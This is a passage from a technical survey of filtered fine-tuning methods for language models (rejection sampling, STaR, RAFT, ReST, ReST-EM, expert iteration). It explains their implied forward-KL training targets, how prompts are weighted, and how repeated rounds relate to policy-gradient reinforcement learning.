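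minimize KL(π_filt || π) over all policies π that the model can represent.

That is an *M-projection*, often expanded as "moment projection", in which the distribution being chosen is the second argument of the KL divergence. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves both statements for binary rewards. The tilted policy is also an I-projection of π_ref onto the set of distributions with the same average reward as the tilted policy.

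The first minimization is over a reverse KL, which is consistent with training minimizing forward KL because selection performs the first step exactly, without gradients, by discarding the failing answers. Only the M-projection depends on what the model can represent. KL-regularized reinforcement learning instead minimizes KL(π || π_β) over the policies in the model family, so it is an I-projection of the tilted policy onto that family.

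A toy model shows the difference. Suppose a prompt asks for two positive whole numbers that add up to 3, the kept answers are "1, 2" and "2, 1" in equal numbers, and the model has to choose the two numbers independently. The M-projection matches how often each number appears in each position, so the model picks 1 or 2 with equal probability both times. It gives both correct answers, but half of its output is "1, 1" or "2, 2". The I-projection of the same target cannot put any probability on those wrong answers, because the divergence would be infinite, so it always gives "1, 2" or always gives "2, 1". Real language models condition each token on the earlier ones, so they could match this target. When they fail to match a target, the errors are harder to characterize, but the M-projection still errs by including wrong answers and the I-projection by leaving out correct ones.

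### How much each prompt counts

The identity holds prompt by prompt, and a training set mixes many prompts. The simplest recipe pools all accepted answers. *WHALE* (2026), for example, describes a system that repeatedly samples a group of attempts per prompt and fine-tunes on every one that the verifier accepts. If each prompt gets M samples, it contributes M Z(x) accepted answers on average, and the pooled loss is, up to scale and a constant,

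E_x[Z(x) KL(π_filt || π)].

A prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a rate of 0.1, and a prompt with no accepted answers does not count. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski et al.) drops a factor of 1/Z(x) in the last line of its derivation of the gradient for filtered fine-tuning. This changes only the step size for a single prompt, but over many prompts the pooled gradient equals the gradient of the average forward KL only if the factor is kept.

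If the model could match every target exactly, any positive weights would lead to the same optimum. The weights matter because prompts share parameters and training stops early. Pooling devotes most of the updates to problems the model already solves, where the initial forward KL is small (0.11 at an acceptance rate of 0.9, compared with 2.3 at 0.1).

Limiting how many answers are kept per prompt changes the weights. The table compares several rules for 16 samples per prompt. Each entry is the expected number of kept answers, or the expected total weight when the developer averages the loss over the passing answers.

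| Rule | Acceptance rate 0.9 | Acceptance rate 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all passing answers | 14.4 | 1.6 | 9 to 1 |
| Keep at most four passing answers | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Keep one passing answer, or average the loss over all of them | 1.0 | 0.81 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Keep the best K answers, whether or not they pass | K | K | 1 to 1 |

Shenfeld and colleagues built a supervised dataset with a cap of one correct solution per mathematics problem. They drew up to 16 solutions to each problem from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and found a correct one for 96 percent of the problems. The other 4 percent had no influence on training. The target was DeepSeek-R1's filtered distribution, not the filtered distribution of the model they trained.

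Song and colleagues show that averaging over a prompt's passing answers gives the prompt an expected weight of 1 − (1 − Z(x))^N, the probability of at least one success in N samples. This averaging rule comes from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes maximizing the average logarithm of the success rate rather than the success rate. *RL2ML* (2026) expresses the difference between these two objectives as a factor of 1/Z(x) in each prompt's gradient. When N is large, that factor cancels the acceptance-rate weighting of a pooled dataset. With few samples, hard prompts still lose weight. For example, at an acceptance rate of 0.01, 16 samples contain a success only 15 percent of the time. *SERA* (2026) proposes allocating more of a fixed sampling budget to prompts that the model seldom solves.

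Keeping the best K answers for each prompt gives every prompt the same weight, but when none of the sampled answers is correct, it trains the model on K wrong ones. BOLT similarly teaches the model to repeat its own mistakes when all samples for a prompt have a reward of 0, because their estimated weights are then all 1. Ranking the answers to all prompts together would favor the prompts on which the reward model gives high scores.

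Deduplication can even reverse the order, so that a harder prompt counts more than an easier one. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each prompt. A question with a single correct answer string, which the model gives 90 percent of the time, contributes one training example after deduplication. A theorem that the model proves 10 percent of the time, in a different way each time, contributes 1.6 on average.

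Answer length can also change the target within a prompt. If the developer divides each answer's loss by its number of tokens, |y|, the answer gets an effective weight of 1/|y|. By the weighting identity, the target becomes proportional to π_filt(y|x)/|y|. If two correct answers of 100 and 400 tokens are equally likely under the reference policy, the shorter one then has four times the target probability of the longer one. Dividing the whole batch's loss by its total number of tokens avoids this, because all answers in the batch share the same divisor.

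### Training on a finite pool

A single pass through fresh samples estimates the forward KL from the intended target. Repeated passes over a stored pool minimize something else. Let p̂ be the distribution that gives each stored answer its share of the pool. The training loss is exactly

H(p̂) + KL(p̂ || π),

and its minimum is a policy that reproduces the pool and nothing else. If the developer keeps one answer per prompt, H(p̂) is 0, and the loss can fall to 0 only if the model recites that answer with certainty. Any other correct solution raises the loss if the model gives it probability.

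A training loss well below H(p), the entropy of the true target, is a sign of memorization, because no policy can have an expected loss below H(p) on fresh samples. H(p) is usually unknown, but a developer can estimate the model's cross-entropy with the true target by measuring the loss on accepted answers held out of training. If that loss rises while the training loss falls, further epochs (passes over the pool) are moving the model away from the target.

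Shu and colleagues calculate how much missing answers lower the reinforcement learning objective J for a policy confined to the pool. If the stored answers account for a share s of the tilted policy's probability, the best such policy falls short of the optimal J by β log(1/s). In the five-answer example with β = 0.455, the optimum is 0.73. If the pool lacks only the second answer, the most common valid one, J can reach at most 0.50, about the same as for the untrained reference policy. Further training on the same pool cannot recover the difference.

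This result cannot apply literally to long answers. A pool of eight proofs contains a negligible share of all the ways to write a valid proof, so the formula would predict an enormous loss for every practical run. Fine-tuned models avoid this loss by generalizing, since training on one proof also raises the probability of similar proofs. The result describes where training would end if the model memorized the pool completely. Early stopping and a varied set of prompts keep a model away from that point, but the formula can't be used to calculate how far.

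Generalization also limits how well filtering can reduce failures. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) lists the lack of an explicit penalty for errors among the method's weaknesses. Rejected samples contribute no gradient, so training treats a wrong answer sampled a hundred times the same as one never sampled. In the idealized policy with a separate score for each answer, wrong answers still lose probability because the correct answers gain it and probabilities sum to one. In a real model, a wrong solution may share its first twenty lines with a kept solution, and training then makes those lines more likely. Training lowers the probability of the faulty step only if the kept solution continues differently at the same point.

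Correct answers that never appear in the pool provide no signal either. A language model assigns almost every string some positive probability, so the obstacle is usually the number of samples. With an acceptance rate of 0.01, about 300 samples are needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Sampling rules that exclude unlikely tokens can make some answers impossible, and then more samples do not help. The model may still learn to solve a prompt with no correct samples by training on other prompts, but the forward-KL identity does not guarantee this.

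### KL-DPG: forward KL with samples from the current policy

Importance weighting makes it possible to estimate the gradient of forward KL with samples from the current policy instead of the target. Multiply and divide by π_θ:

−E_p[∇_θ log π_θ(y|x)] = −E_{π_θ}[(p(y|x)/π_θ(y|x)) ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x)].

The average of ∇_θ log π_θ over the policy's own samples is zero, since its probabilities always sum to one. Subtracting 1 from the ratio therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged and gives

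∇_θ KL(p || π_θ) = −E_{π_θ}[(p(y|x)/π_θ(y|x) − 1) ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x)].

This is the update used in *KL-DPG*, where DPG stands for distributional policy gradient. For the filtered distribution, the ratio is π_ref(y|x)/[Z(x) π_θ(y|x)] for a passing answer and 0 for a failing one. The developer needs the verifier, the reference policy's probability for each sampled answer, and an estimate of Z(x). *Whatever Remains Must Be True* estimated Z(x) from the four answers per problem already generated for training, and found no clear advantage in a more careful estimate from 128 reference samples.

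Suppose that partway through training, the policy in the five-answer example has become (0.20, 0.04, 0.66, 0.05, 0.05), while the target is still (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). A sample of the first answer has a coefficient of 0, because its probability already matches the target. A sample of the second has a coefficient of +10. A sample of the third has a coefficient of −0.45 because the policy produces that answer too often, even though it is correct. Wrong answers have a coefficient of −1, so failed samples contribute to this estimate of the gradient, unlike in filtered fine-tuning.

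Kruszewski and colleagues describe two differences between KL-DPG and rejection-sampling fine-tuning in an appendix to *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. KL-DPG uses samples more efficiently because it draws them from the updated policy, which passes the verifier more often than the reference policy does. It also keeps drawing new samples, so it has no fixed pool to overfit. A developer using rejection sampling could also avoid a fixed pool by continually filtering new answers from the reference policy, though a smaller share of them would pass the verifier.

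The gradient formula also shows that KL-DPG's updates stop when the policy reaches the target, because every coefficient is then 0. In filtered fine-tuning, each batch still raises the probability of whichever answers it contains. These updates cancel only on average, and Huang and colleagues prove that their variance stays positive in general even when the policy matches the target exactly.

The weakness of KL-DPG is the importance ratio. If the policy's probability for the second answer fell to 0.004, the correct coefficient would be 109, and it would apply to only one sample in 250. Such rare, large updates make training unstable, so the experiments in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* capped the coefficient at 10. In this example, the cap makes the correction more than ten times smaller. If the answer stops appearing in samples, there is no correction, even though the forward KL is large.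 Filtered fine-tuning on reference samples avoids this problem because the reference policy keeps producing the second answer at its original rate.

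## RAFT, ReST and expert iteration, step by step

RAFT, ReST and expert iteration all run the same loop of sampling, selection and supervised training. In each round, the selection rule and the model that generates the answers together determine the target distribution. The model that training starts from and the amount of training affect only how close the policy gets to that target.

The loop comes from game playing, where Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced it as expert iteration in 2017. A policy guides a search through possible moves, the search finds better moves than the policy would choose alone, and the distribution of moves that the search returns becomes the policy's training target. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) points out that most versions for language models replace the search with plain sampling. The target is then a selected version of the model's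 own distribution.

### A single round, and Llama 2

The simplest version runs the loop once. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues applied it to school mathematics under the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They sampled several solutions to each problem, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned on them. The target is the distribution of the model that produced the samples, filtered to correct solutions.

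Meta's Llama 2 chat models made the name widely known, but their developers selected answers with a reward model and ran several rounds. According to *Llama 2* (2023), they sampled K answers to each prompt from the latest version of the model, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the next version on the kept answers. They used only this method through the fourth version, then also applied PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to the fine-tuned model before sampling again.

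Each version's target was thus the best-of-K distribution of an earlier version, with two complications. First, only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples, and the smaller models trained on them, so a 7-billion-parameter model's target was the best-of-K distribution of a model ten times its size. Second, the developers used only samples from the version just before until the third version proved worse than its predecessors at writing rhymes. They then added the best samples from all earlier versions, which made the target a mixture of several best-of-K distributions. They report that this fixed the problem but give no figures.

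### STaR and the effect of a hint

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the loop to teach GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to reason in writing before it answers. In each round, the model wrote one rationale and one answer for every training question, with a few worked examples in the prompt. The researchers kept the rationales that led to the correct answer. For each question the model missed, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for a rationale again. They added the successful rationales to the training set without the hint, then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on everything they had kept. The fine-tuned model generated the rationales for the next round.

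The hint is there because filtering produces no training data for a question that the model always gets wrong. But it also changes the target. For a question x with correct answer y, filtering randomly sampled rationales r gives the posterior

p(r|x,y) = p(r|x) p(y|x,r) / p(y|x).

Under this posterior, a rationale that is unlikely without the hint stays unlikely relative to others that lead to the same answer. Putting y in the prompt samples from a different distribution, the model's response to the new prompt, where the most likely continuation may justify the given answer rather than derive it.

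Suppose that without the hint, the model writes a sound derivation of the correct answer 8 percent of the time, a circular justification of it 2 percent of the time, and reaches a wrong answer otherwise. Filtering keeps 10 percent of the samples, and 80 percent of those are sound. With the hint, the model might write the sound derivation 30 percent of the time and the circular one 60 percent. Filtering then keeps 90 percent of the samples, but only a third of those are sound. Weighting each rationale by its probability without the hint, divided by its probability with it, would restore the original proportions. Zelikman and colleagues describe the hinted model as a proposal distribution, the usual term for a sampler that needs such weights, but their algorithm does not apply any.

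Circular rationales did appear in the experiments. One recurring error was to assert that the answer must have some property and that the chosen option has it, and stop there. Singh and colleagues later tried hints in preliminary experiments and found many more solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, Zelikman and colleagues nevertheless found that hints raised accuracy from 68.8 to 72.5 percent. GPT-J trained to answer directly scored 60.0 percent. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, hints made little difference (10.7 percent with them, 10.1 without), and the researchers ran more than 30 rounds. On adding numbers of up to five digits, the model reached 89.5 percent after 16 rounds. A multiple-choice filter also passes lucky guesses. If a model can work out half of the answers and guesses the rest from five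 options, one in six of its correct answers is a lucky guess.

Zelikman and colleagues sampled GPT-J's rationales at a low temperature, which nearly always picks the most likely token. The target for each question then contains little more than one answer, or nothing if that answer is wrong. They also tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 in place of hints, but this produced worse models because more of the correct answers followed from bad reasoning. Later work with larger models sampled at 0.7 or above without this problem.

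### RAFT: the best of K, round after round

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) selects samples by rank. In the language-model experiments in *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), each round samples K answers from the current model for each of 2,048 prompts and keeps the highest-reward answer for each prompt. The current model then trains on the 2,048 kept answers for two epochs and generates the next round's samples. The rounds stop when the average reward levels off.

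Each round's target is the best-of-K distribution of the previous round's model. If training matched every target exactly, two rounds with K = 8 would give the best-of-64 distribution of the original model.

The developer can add a penalty for drifting from the initial model by ranking answers on

r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the current model and π_ref the initial one. The penalty is zero in the first round, when the two are the same. In later rounds it lowers the rank of answers that training has already made more likely.

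Dong and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B, after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses in a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. At a sampling temperature of 0.85, the average reward on test prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.18 with K = 8, 2.25 with K = 16 and 2.33 with K = 32. The reward leveled off after 15 to 18 rounds with K = 8 and after 10 to 12 with the larger values of K.

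These rewards are lower than one might expect. Before any RAFT training, the best of eight answers from the starting model averaged 2.91 at the same temperature. After all its rounds, the K = 8 model averaged 2.18 from single answers, so it apparently never reached the average reward of its first target. The two figures may come from different prompts and sampling settings, but the gap is large. A round of two epochs on 2,048 examples seems to move the model only part of the way toward the best-of-K distribution, so calculations that assume an exact match each round overstate how fast RAFT progresses.

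RAFT with K = 32 and a temperature of 1 reached a reward of 2.29, against 2.08 for PPO with a KL penalty of 0.1. Human judges preferred RAFT's answer on 66 of 100 prompts and PPO's on 14. RAFT's advantage depended on the settings. With the KL penalty halved, PPO reached 2.16, about the same as RAFT with K = 8 at the same temperature (2.14), and judges preferred RAFT with K = 32 on 44 prompts and PPO on 32. Memory limits also restricted PPO to training small adapter matrices, while RAFT updated the whole model.

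### ReST: one pool of samples, rising thresholds

ReST uses each batch of samples several times because sampling takes the most compute in the loop. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine et al., 2023) divides the procedure into two kinds of step. In a Grow step, the current model generates many outputs for each input, a reward model scores them, and the developer adds them to the original human-written data. In an Improve step, the developer fine-tunes the model on all the data that scores above a threshold τ. Several Improve steps follow each Grow step. Each one continues from the model the last one produced, with a higher threshold and a lower learning rate.

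An appendix gives the target explicitly. If λ is the share of generated data in the pool, p_data the distribution of the human data and π_k the model that generated the samples, an Improve step minimizes forward KL from

p_τ(x,y) ∝ (1 − λ) p_data(x,y) + λ π_k(x,y) if r(x,y) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

The human data remains in the target to keep the model from drifting, and its share can grow as the threshold rises. In one experiment, the pool held 100 generated translations for each human one. If a tenth of the generated translations and half of the human ones passed the threshold, the human share would rise from 1 percent to about 5 percent.

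The intermediate thresholds do not affect the final target. In the earlier four-answer example, removing the worst answer and then the second-worst leaves the same distribution, (0, 0, 0.667, 0.333), as removing both at once. The intermediate steps help with optimization because the model first trains on a large set of fairly good outputs, so it has less left to learn from the small set that passes the strictest threshold.

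Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on machine translation. They chose thresholds from 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a normalized reward scale. They sampled 100 translations per sentence for German to English, 25 for Chinese to English, and 1,000 for an internal English-to-Chinese dataset. The table gives average rewards for the German-to-English task on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Average reward |
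|---|---|
| Supervised, human data only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps after the last | 83.1 |
| PPO with a similar amount of data | 71.6 |

Most of the gain from the first Grow step came from filtering, since training on unfiltered samples added only one point. A second Grow step added 5.3 points on this task but only 0.8 on the internal dataset.

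Human raters preferred every ReST variant to the supervised model, but their ranking of the variants differed from the reward model's. They rated the variant with a single Grow step highest, even though a second Grow step increased the reward further. The researchers suspect that the reward model became less reliable as the policy's translations moved away from those the reward model was trained on. They had already found that repeating a sentence sometimes raised its score.

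Gulcehre and colleagues describe RAFT as a special case of ReST, with one Improve step per Grow step and a threshold at a fixed quantile of the sampled rewards. This matches best-of-K selection if the quantile is computed separately for each prompt.

### ReST-EM: filtering as expectation-maximization

Singh and colleagues simplified ReST for problems with a verifier and called the result ReST-EM, after *expectation-maximization*, a classical method for fitting models with unobserved variables. Here the unobserved variable is the answer, and the quantity to maximize is the logarithm of the probability of success. With a verifier, that probability is the current policy's acceptance rate, written Z_θ(x) for a policy with parameters θ. For any distribution q over passing answers, Jensen's inequality gives

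log Z_θ(x) ≥ −KL(q || π_θ).

The E-step chooses the q that maximizes the right-hand side for the current policy. This q is the policy's filtered distribution, and it makes the two sides equal. The M-step holds q fixed and changes θ to reduce KL(q || π_θ), the forward KL that supervised training on the accepted answers minimizes. Reducing this divergence raises the lower bound on log Z_θ(x) by the same amount. In Dymetman's five-answer example, the divergence starts at 0.69 and the acceptance rate at 0.5. If training lowers the divergence to 0.2, the new acceptance rate is at least e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82.

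When many prompts are weighted equally, the argument shows that the average of log Z_θ(x) cannot fall. If the developer pools all accepted answers, so that easy prompts count more, a similar argument using log a ≤ a − 1 shows that the average acceptance rate cannot fall. Both results assume unlimited samples and a training step that does at least as well as leaving the policy unchanged, and they apply only to the training prompts.

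In each round, Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 per problem on the introductory part of APPS, a programming benchmark. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem. This cap limits the extra weight of easy problems, and it doesn't change the target for each problem if the correct solutions are chosen at random. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so the target was somewhat narrower than the model's full filtered distribution.

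Each round fine-tuned the base model again, as in STaR, using samples from the latest model. Restarting from the base model does not change the target, because the training samples still come from the latest model, but it limits how far the weights can drift over several rounds. In a comparison of models trained on APPS, restarting and continuing from the latest model gave similar APPS scores, but restarting transferred much better to HumanEval, another programming benchmark.

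The models were versions of Google's PaLM 2. On MATH, accuracy rose by 5.9 percentage points for the small version and 6.3 for the large one. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions also beat fine-tuning on human-written ones, even when both sets had one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so problems.

Most of the improvement came in the first round. On MATH, the large model reached 41.0 percent after two rounds and 41.9 after three. On APPS, the second round lowered both the test score and the HumanEval score, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. The researchers blame overfitting, since APPS supplied only 2,342 training problems, a third as many as MATH.

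If the model matched its first target exactly, every sample would pass the verifier, and a second round of filtering would change nothing. The benefit of a second round must therefore come from the remaining gap between the model and that target, or from problems that only the improved model can solve. Singh and colleagues tested whether drawing more samples in one round would work as well as adding rounds. A single round with three times as many samples from the base model reached 40.3 percent, below both the second and third rounds. The differences are small, and these were single runs. In another of their experiments, training on 4,000 problems gave a slightly lower score than training on 2,000, which they attributed to chance.

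The table sets the algorithms side by side. "Latest model" means the model that the previous round produced.

| Method | Sampler | Selection rule | Model from which training starts | Number of rounds | Implied target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-round rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Initial model | Correct answer | Base model | 1 | Filtered distribution of the initial model |
| Llama 2 | Latest 70B model | Highest reward among K | Base model | Several, with PPO added after the fourth version | Best-of-K distribution of the latest model, later mixed with those of earlier versions |
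| STaR | Latest model at low temperature, with a hint after a failure | Correct answer | Base model | 16 on addition, more than 30 on GSM8K | The likeliest answer if correct, otherwise the hinted model's correct answers |
| RAFT | Latest model | Highest reward among K | Latest model | About 10 to 18 | Best-of-K distribution of the latest model |
| ReST | Latest model, plus human data | Reward above a rising threshold | Latest model | 1 or 2 Grow steps, each with up to 5 Improve steps | Mixture of model and human data, conditioned on exceeding the threshold |
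| ReST-EM | Latest model | Correct answer, at most 10 per problem | Base model | Up to 3 | Filtered distribution of the latest model |

### Expert iteration in 2025 and 2026

More recent systems have run the loop for longer and reintroduced search. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search...*, trained BFS-Prover-V2 to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The model proposes one proof step at a time, and a tree search explores the most promising partial proofs. Each round ran about ten million searches over about three million statements, and the model then trained on the steps from successful proofs. The target is the distribution of steps in the proofs that the search finds, including proofs that the model might rarely complete alone.

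Xin and colleagues added a second filter, which discards the steps to which the model assigns the highest and lowest probabilities. They considered the most probable steps too easy for the model to learn from, and found that the least probable were mostly needlessly complicated. If several different steps from the same position lead to a proof, this filter shifts the target distribution away from the step the model rates most probable. If the only successful step is among the most probable, the position drops out of the training set.

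Even so, progress stalled every few rounds. The researchers then had the current prover solve all earlier problems again, which often gave shorter proofs. They filtered the results more strictly and used them to train a fresh model from a general pretrained checkpoint. This model scored lower at first but overtook the old one as the rounds resumed. The researchers attribute the stalls to the prover settling into a narrow style of proof.

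The 7-billion-parameter version proved 82.4 percent of the theorems in miniF2F, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, compared with 73.0 percent for its predecessor of the same size. The 32-billion-parameter version proved 86.1 percent. The headline figure of 95.1 percent does not measure expert iteration alone, because it also relies on a separate general-purpose model to divide each theorem into smaller goals.

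A small system makes it easier to test whether later rounds help because of new solutions or only because of extra training. *HexIt* (Narayanan and Persson, 2026) trains a 0.46-million-parameter network to divide solid shapes into six-sided blocks for engineering simulations. A typical successful attempt takes about 150 decisions, and choosing at random never succeeds. The network first imitates solutions that the researchers construct directly. Then, for up to five rounds, it attempts 12,000 training shapes, mostly those not yet solved, and trains on the original examples plus an archive of the best one or two solutions to each shape.

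On large test shapes with corners and edges cut off at an angle, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts rose from 20 to 36 percent. On small shapes of the same kind, it rose from 92 to 94 percent. Neither the initial nor the final network solved any of the four shapes whose corner types were absent from training. One of the two training runs peaked in round three, and the other was still improving in round five.

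As a control, Narayanan and Persson froze the archive after the first round and continued training with the same number of samples and updates. The validation score rose only from 0.533 to 0.540, while the run that kept adding solutions reached 0.574. This suggests that new solutions drive the later gains, but the control used one run, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two just includes zero.

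They also tried PPO, GRPO and a related algorithm from the same starting network, and all three made it worse. This is weaker evidence for expert iteration than it sounds, because the settings came from an earlier pilot and a safeguard on update size stopped several runs after 20 of the planned 1,000 steps in each iteration. The experiment also compared each algorithm with the starting network, not with expert iteration on the same shapes.

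### The role in current training pipelines

Developers of large language models now often combine filtered fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an intermediate form. In each round of post-training, Meta sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the previous round's best model or the best model for a particular skill. Meta then used a reward model to choose one answer per prompt for the next supervised dataset.

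One current use of rejection-sampling fine-tuning is to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) does this in one of its training recipes for a system that answers questions about weather data by writing and running code. The 4-billion-parameter model earned full marks on 31.7 percent of its attempts and the 27-billion-parameter model on 55.0 percent. The developers kept at most two successful attempts per question, preferring those with fewer errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses, so the target favors correct solutions that are short and have few errors.

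Filtered fine-tuning is also used between stages of reinforcement learning. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with supervised learning on a small set of worked solutions, then reinforcement learning, then supervised learning on selected outputs of the resulting model, and then reinforcement learning again. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) reports a similar sequence for a model that reasons about images and physical tasks. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, its developers sampled four solutions per question, applied that stage's correctness check and two other filters, and kept about a million examples. They trained a clean pretrained checkpoint on these examples and started the second stage from the result.

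In such a pipeline, the sampler is a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. Forward-KL training fits the new model to cover the sampler's correct answers, so any solutions that reinforcement learning made very rare will also be rare in the training set. Restarting from a clean checkpoint removes the changes that reinforcement learning made to the weights, but the training data still contains more of the solutions it made more likely.

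Fine-tuning on filtered samples can also merge specialists. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model whose developers used GRPO to train a separate version for each domain, then trained one model on selected samples from all the versions. The target for each prompt is the selected output of that domain's specialist, so the merged model is trained toward a combination of skills that none of the specialists had.

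## How repeated filtering approaches policy-gradient RL

Filtered fine-tuning has a fixed target only while the model that produces the samples stays fixed. RAFT, ReST and expert iteration sample from the updated model in each new round, so the target changes too. The result depends on how closely the model fits each target before it samples again, which can range from fitting every target exactly to taking a single gradient step on each fresh batch. The single-step version is a policy-gradient method, the kind of reinforcement learning that raises the average reward by gradient ascent on the model's own samples.

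### Rounds that fit their targets exactly

Suppose that training reproduces each round's target perfectly. With a verifier, the process then ends after one round, because every later sample passes.

With exponential weighting, every round keeps moving the policy. One round multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r(x,y)/β), up to a constant, so T rounds multiply it by exp(T r(x,y)/β). The result is the reward-tilted policy with β/T in place of β. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) shows the same compounding without deliberate reinforcement learning. In the paper's setting, people pick a favorite among K generated images, the picks end up online, and the next generation of the image model trains on them. If people pick an image with probability proportional to e^r, each generation approaches a multiplication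 by e^r as K grows. In that limit, the model after t generations matches the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. For finite K, one generation can raise an image's probability at most K-fold.

Best-of-N selection compounds even faster. If one sample scores no higher than y with probability p_≤(y), the best of N samples does so with probability p_≤(y)^N. A second round samples from the resulting distribution and raises this probability to the Nth power again, giving p_≤(y)^(N²). M rounds are therefore equivalent to best-of-N^M from the original model, which Sessa and colleagues use to avoid choosing a large N in advance. Ten rounds of best-of-2 have the same target as best-of-1,024 but need only 20 samples per prompt.

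The table applies three rules to the earlier example of four answers with reference probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each entry is the probability of the best answer.

| Selection rule | Start | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that admits the top two answers | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Exponential weighting, β = 1 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
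| Best of 2 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.97 |

With graded rewards, the number of rounds acts like 1/β, so adding rounds weakens the regularization even if no other setting changes. Ferbach and colleagues prove that their loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to the highest-reward outputs, provided the starting model gives those outputs positive probability. Each round raises the average of e^r by an amount at least proportional to the variance of e^r, so progress can slow as the outputs' rewards become more similar.

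### One gradient step on each fresh batch

Real rounds stop well short of an exact fit. In the limiting case, the developer samples from the current policy, takes one supervised step on the accepted answers, and samples again. Write Z_θ(x) for the current policy's acceptance rate, which is also its probability of success. The gradient of its logarithm is

∇_θ log Z_θ(x) = Σ_{y passes} ∇_θ π_θ(y|x) / Z_θ(x)

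= Σ_{y passes} [π_θ(y|x) / Z_θ(x)] ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x)

= E_{π_θ}[∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) | y passes].

The second line uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π. The last line is the average supervised gradient on accepted answers, so each step performs gradient ascent on the log success probability. Davis and Recht (2025) give this derivation in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves the same result.

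REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, multiplies the gradient of each sampled answer's log-probability by its reward. With a reward of 0 or 1, its expected update is

E_{π_θ}[r(x,y) ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x)] = ∇_θ Z_θ(x) = Z_θ(x) ∇_θ log Z_θ(x).

For one prompt, the filtered fine-tuning update and the REINFORCE update point in the same direction and differ only in length. In Dymetman's five-answer example, where half of the samples pass the filter, the REINFORCE update is half as long as the fine-tuning update.

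With many prompts, the factor Z_θ(x), the acceptance rate for prompt x, changes the objective. REINFORCE maximizes the average success probability, while filtering with equal weight per prompt maximizes the average log success probability. Pooling all accepted answers restores the factor because it weights each prompt by its acceptance rate. One step on a pooled, freshly sampled set of accepted answers is therefore exactly a REINFORCE step in expectation.

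With N samples per prompt, averaging over the accepted ones falls between the two objectives. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* expresses this through pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct:

∇_θ log Z_θ(x) = Σ_{k≥1} (1/k) ∇_θ pass@k(x).

REINFORCE optimizes only the first term, while averaging over the accepted answers among N samples optimizes the first N terms. Drawing more samples therefore changes the objective as well as reducing the noise. Davis and Recht reach an equivalent result and add that a developer can target the logarithm exactly by sampling until a fixed number of correct answers has appeared.

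They also find that GRPO in effect maximizes the arcsine of √Z_θ(x) when groups are large, because it divides each reward's deviation from its group average by the group's standard deviation. The table shows how strongly each method weights the gradient of a prompt's success probability.

| Method | Z = 0.01 | Z = 0.1 | Z = 0.5 | Z = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, or pooled accepted answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
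| GRPO | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Average over accepted answers, 16 samples | 15 | 8.1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Exact log success probability | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these weightings. All the objectives increase with the success probability, so a model that can solve every prompt has the same optima under each. The weighting can still determine whether training makes progress. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* treats ImageNet classification as a reinforcement learning problem, with a reward of 1 for the right label. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from its low initial success rate, even with many samples per image. Averaging over only the successful samples closely tracked ordinary cross-entropy training, given enough samples.

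### A target that moves with the policy

The gradient identity and the forward-KL account agree at the moment of sampling, because the average gradient on accepted answers is the negative gradient of KL(p || π_θ), where p is the current policy's filtered distribution, held fixed. They differ after the step, when fresh samples change the target. If the target stayed fixed, later steps would correct any answer that had become too common. With fresh samples, the target becomes the new policy's filtered distribution, which has the same odds between correct answers as the new policy, so later steps don't pull those odds back to their original values.

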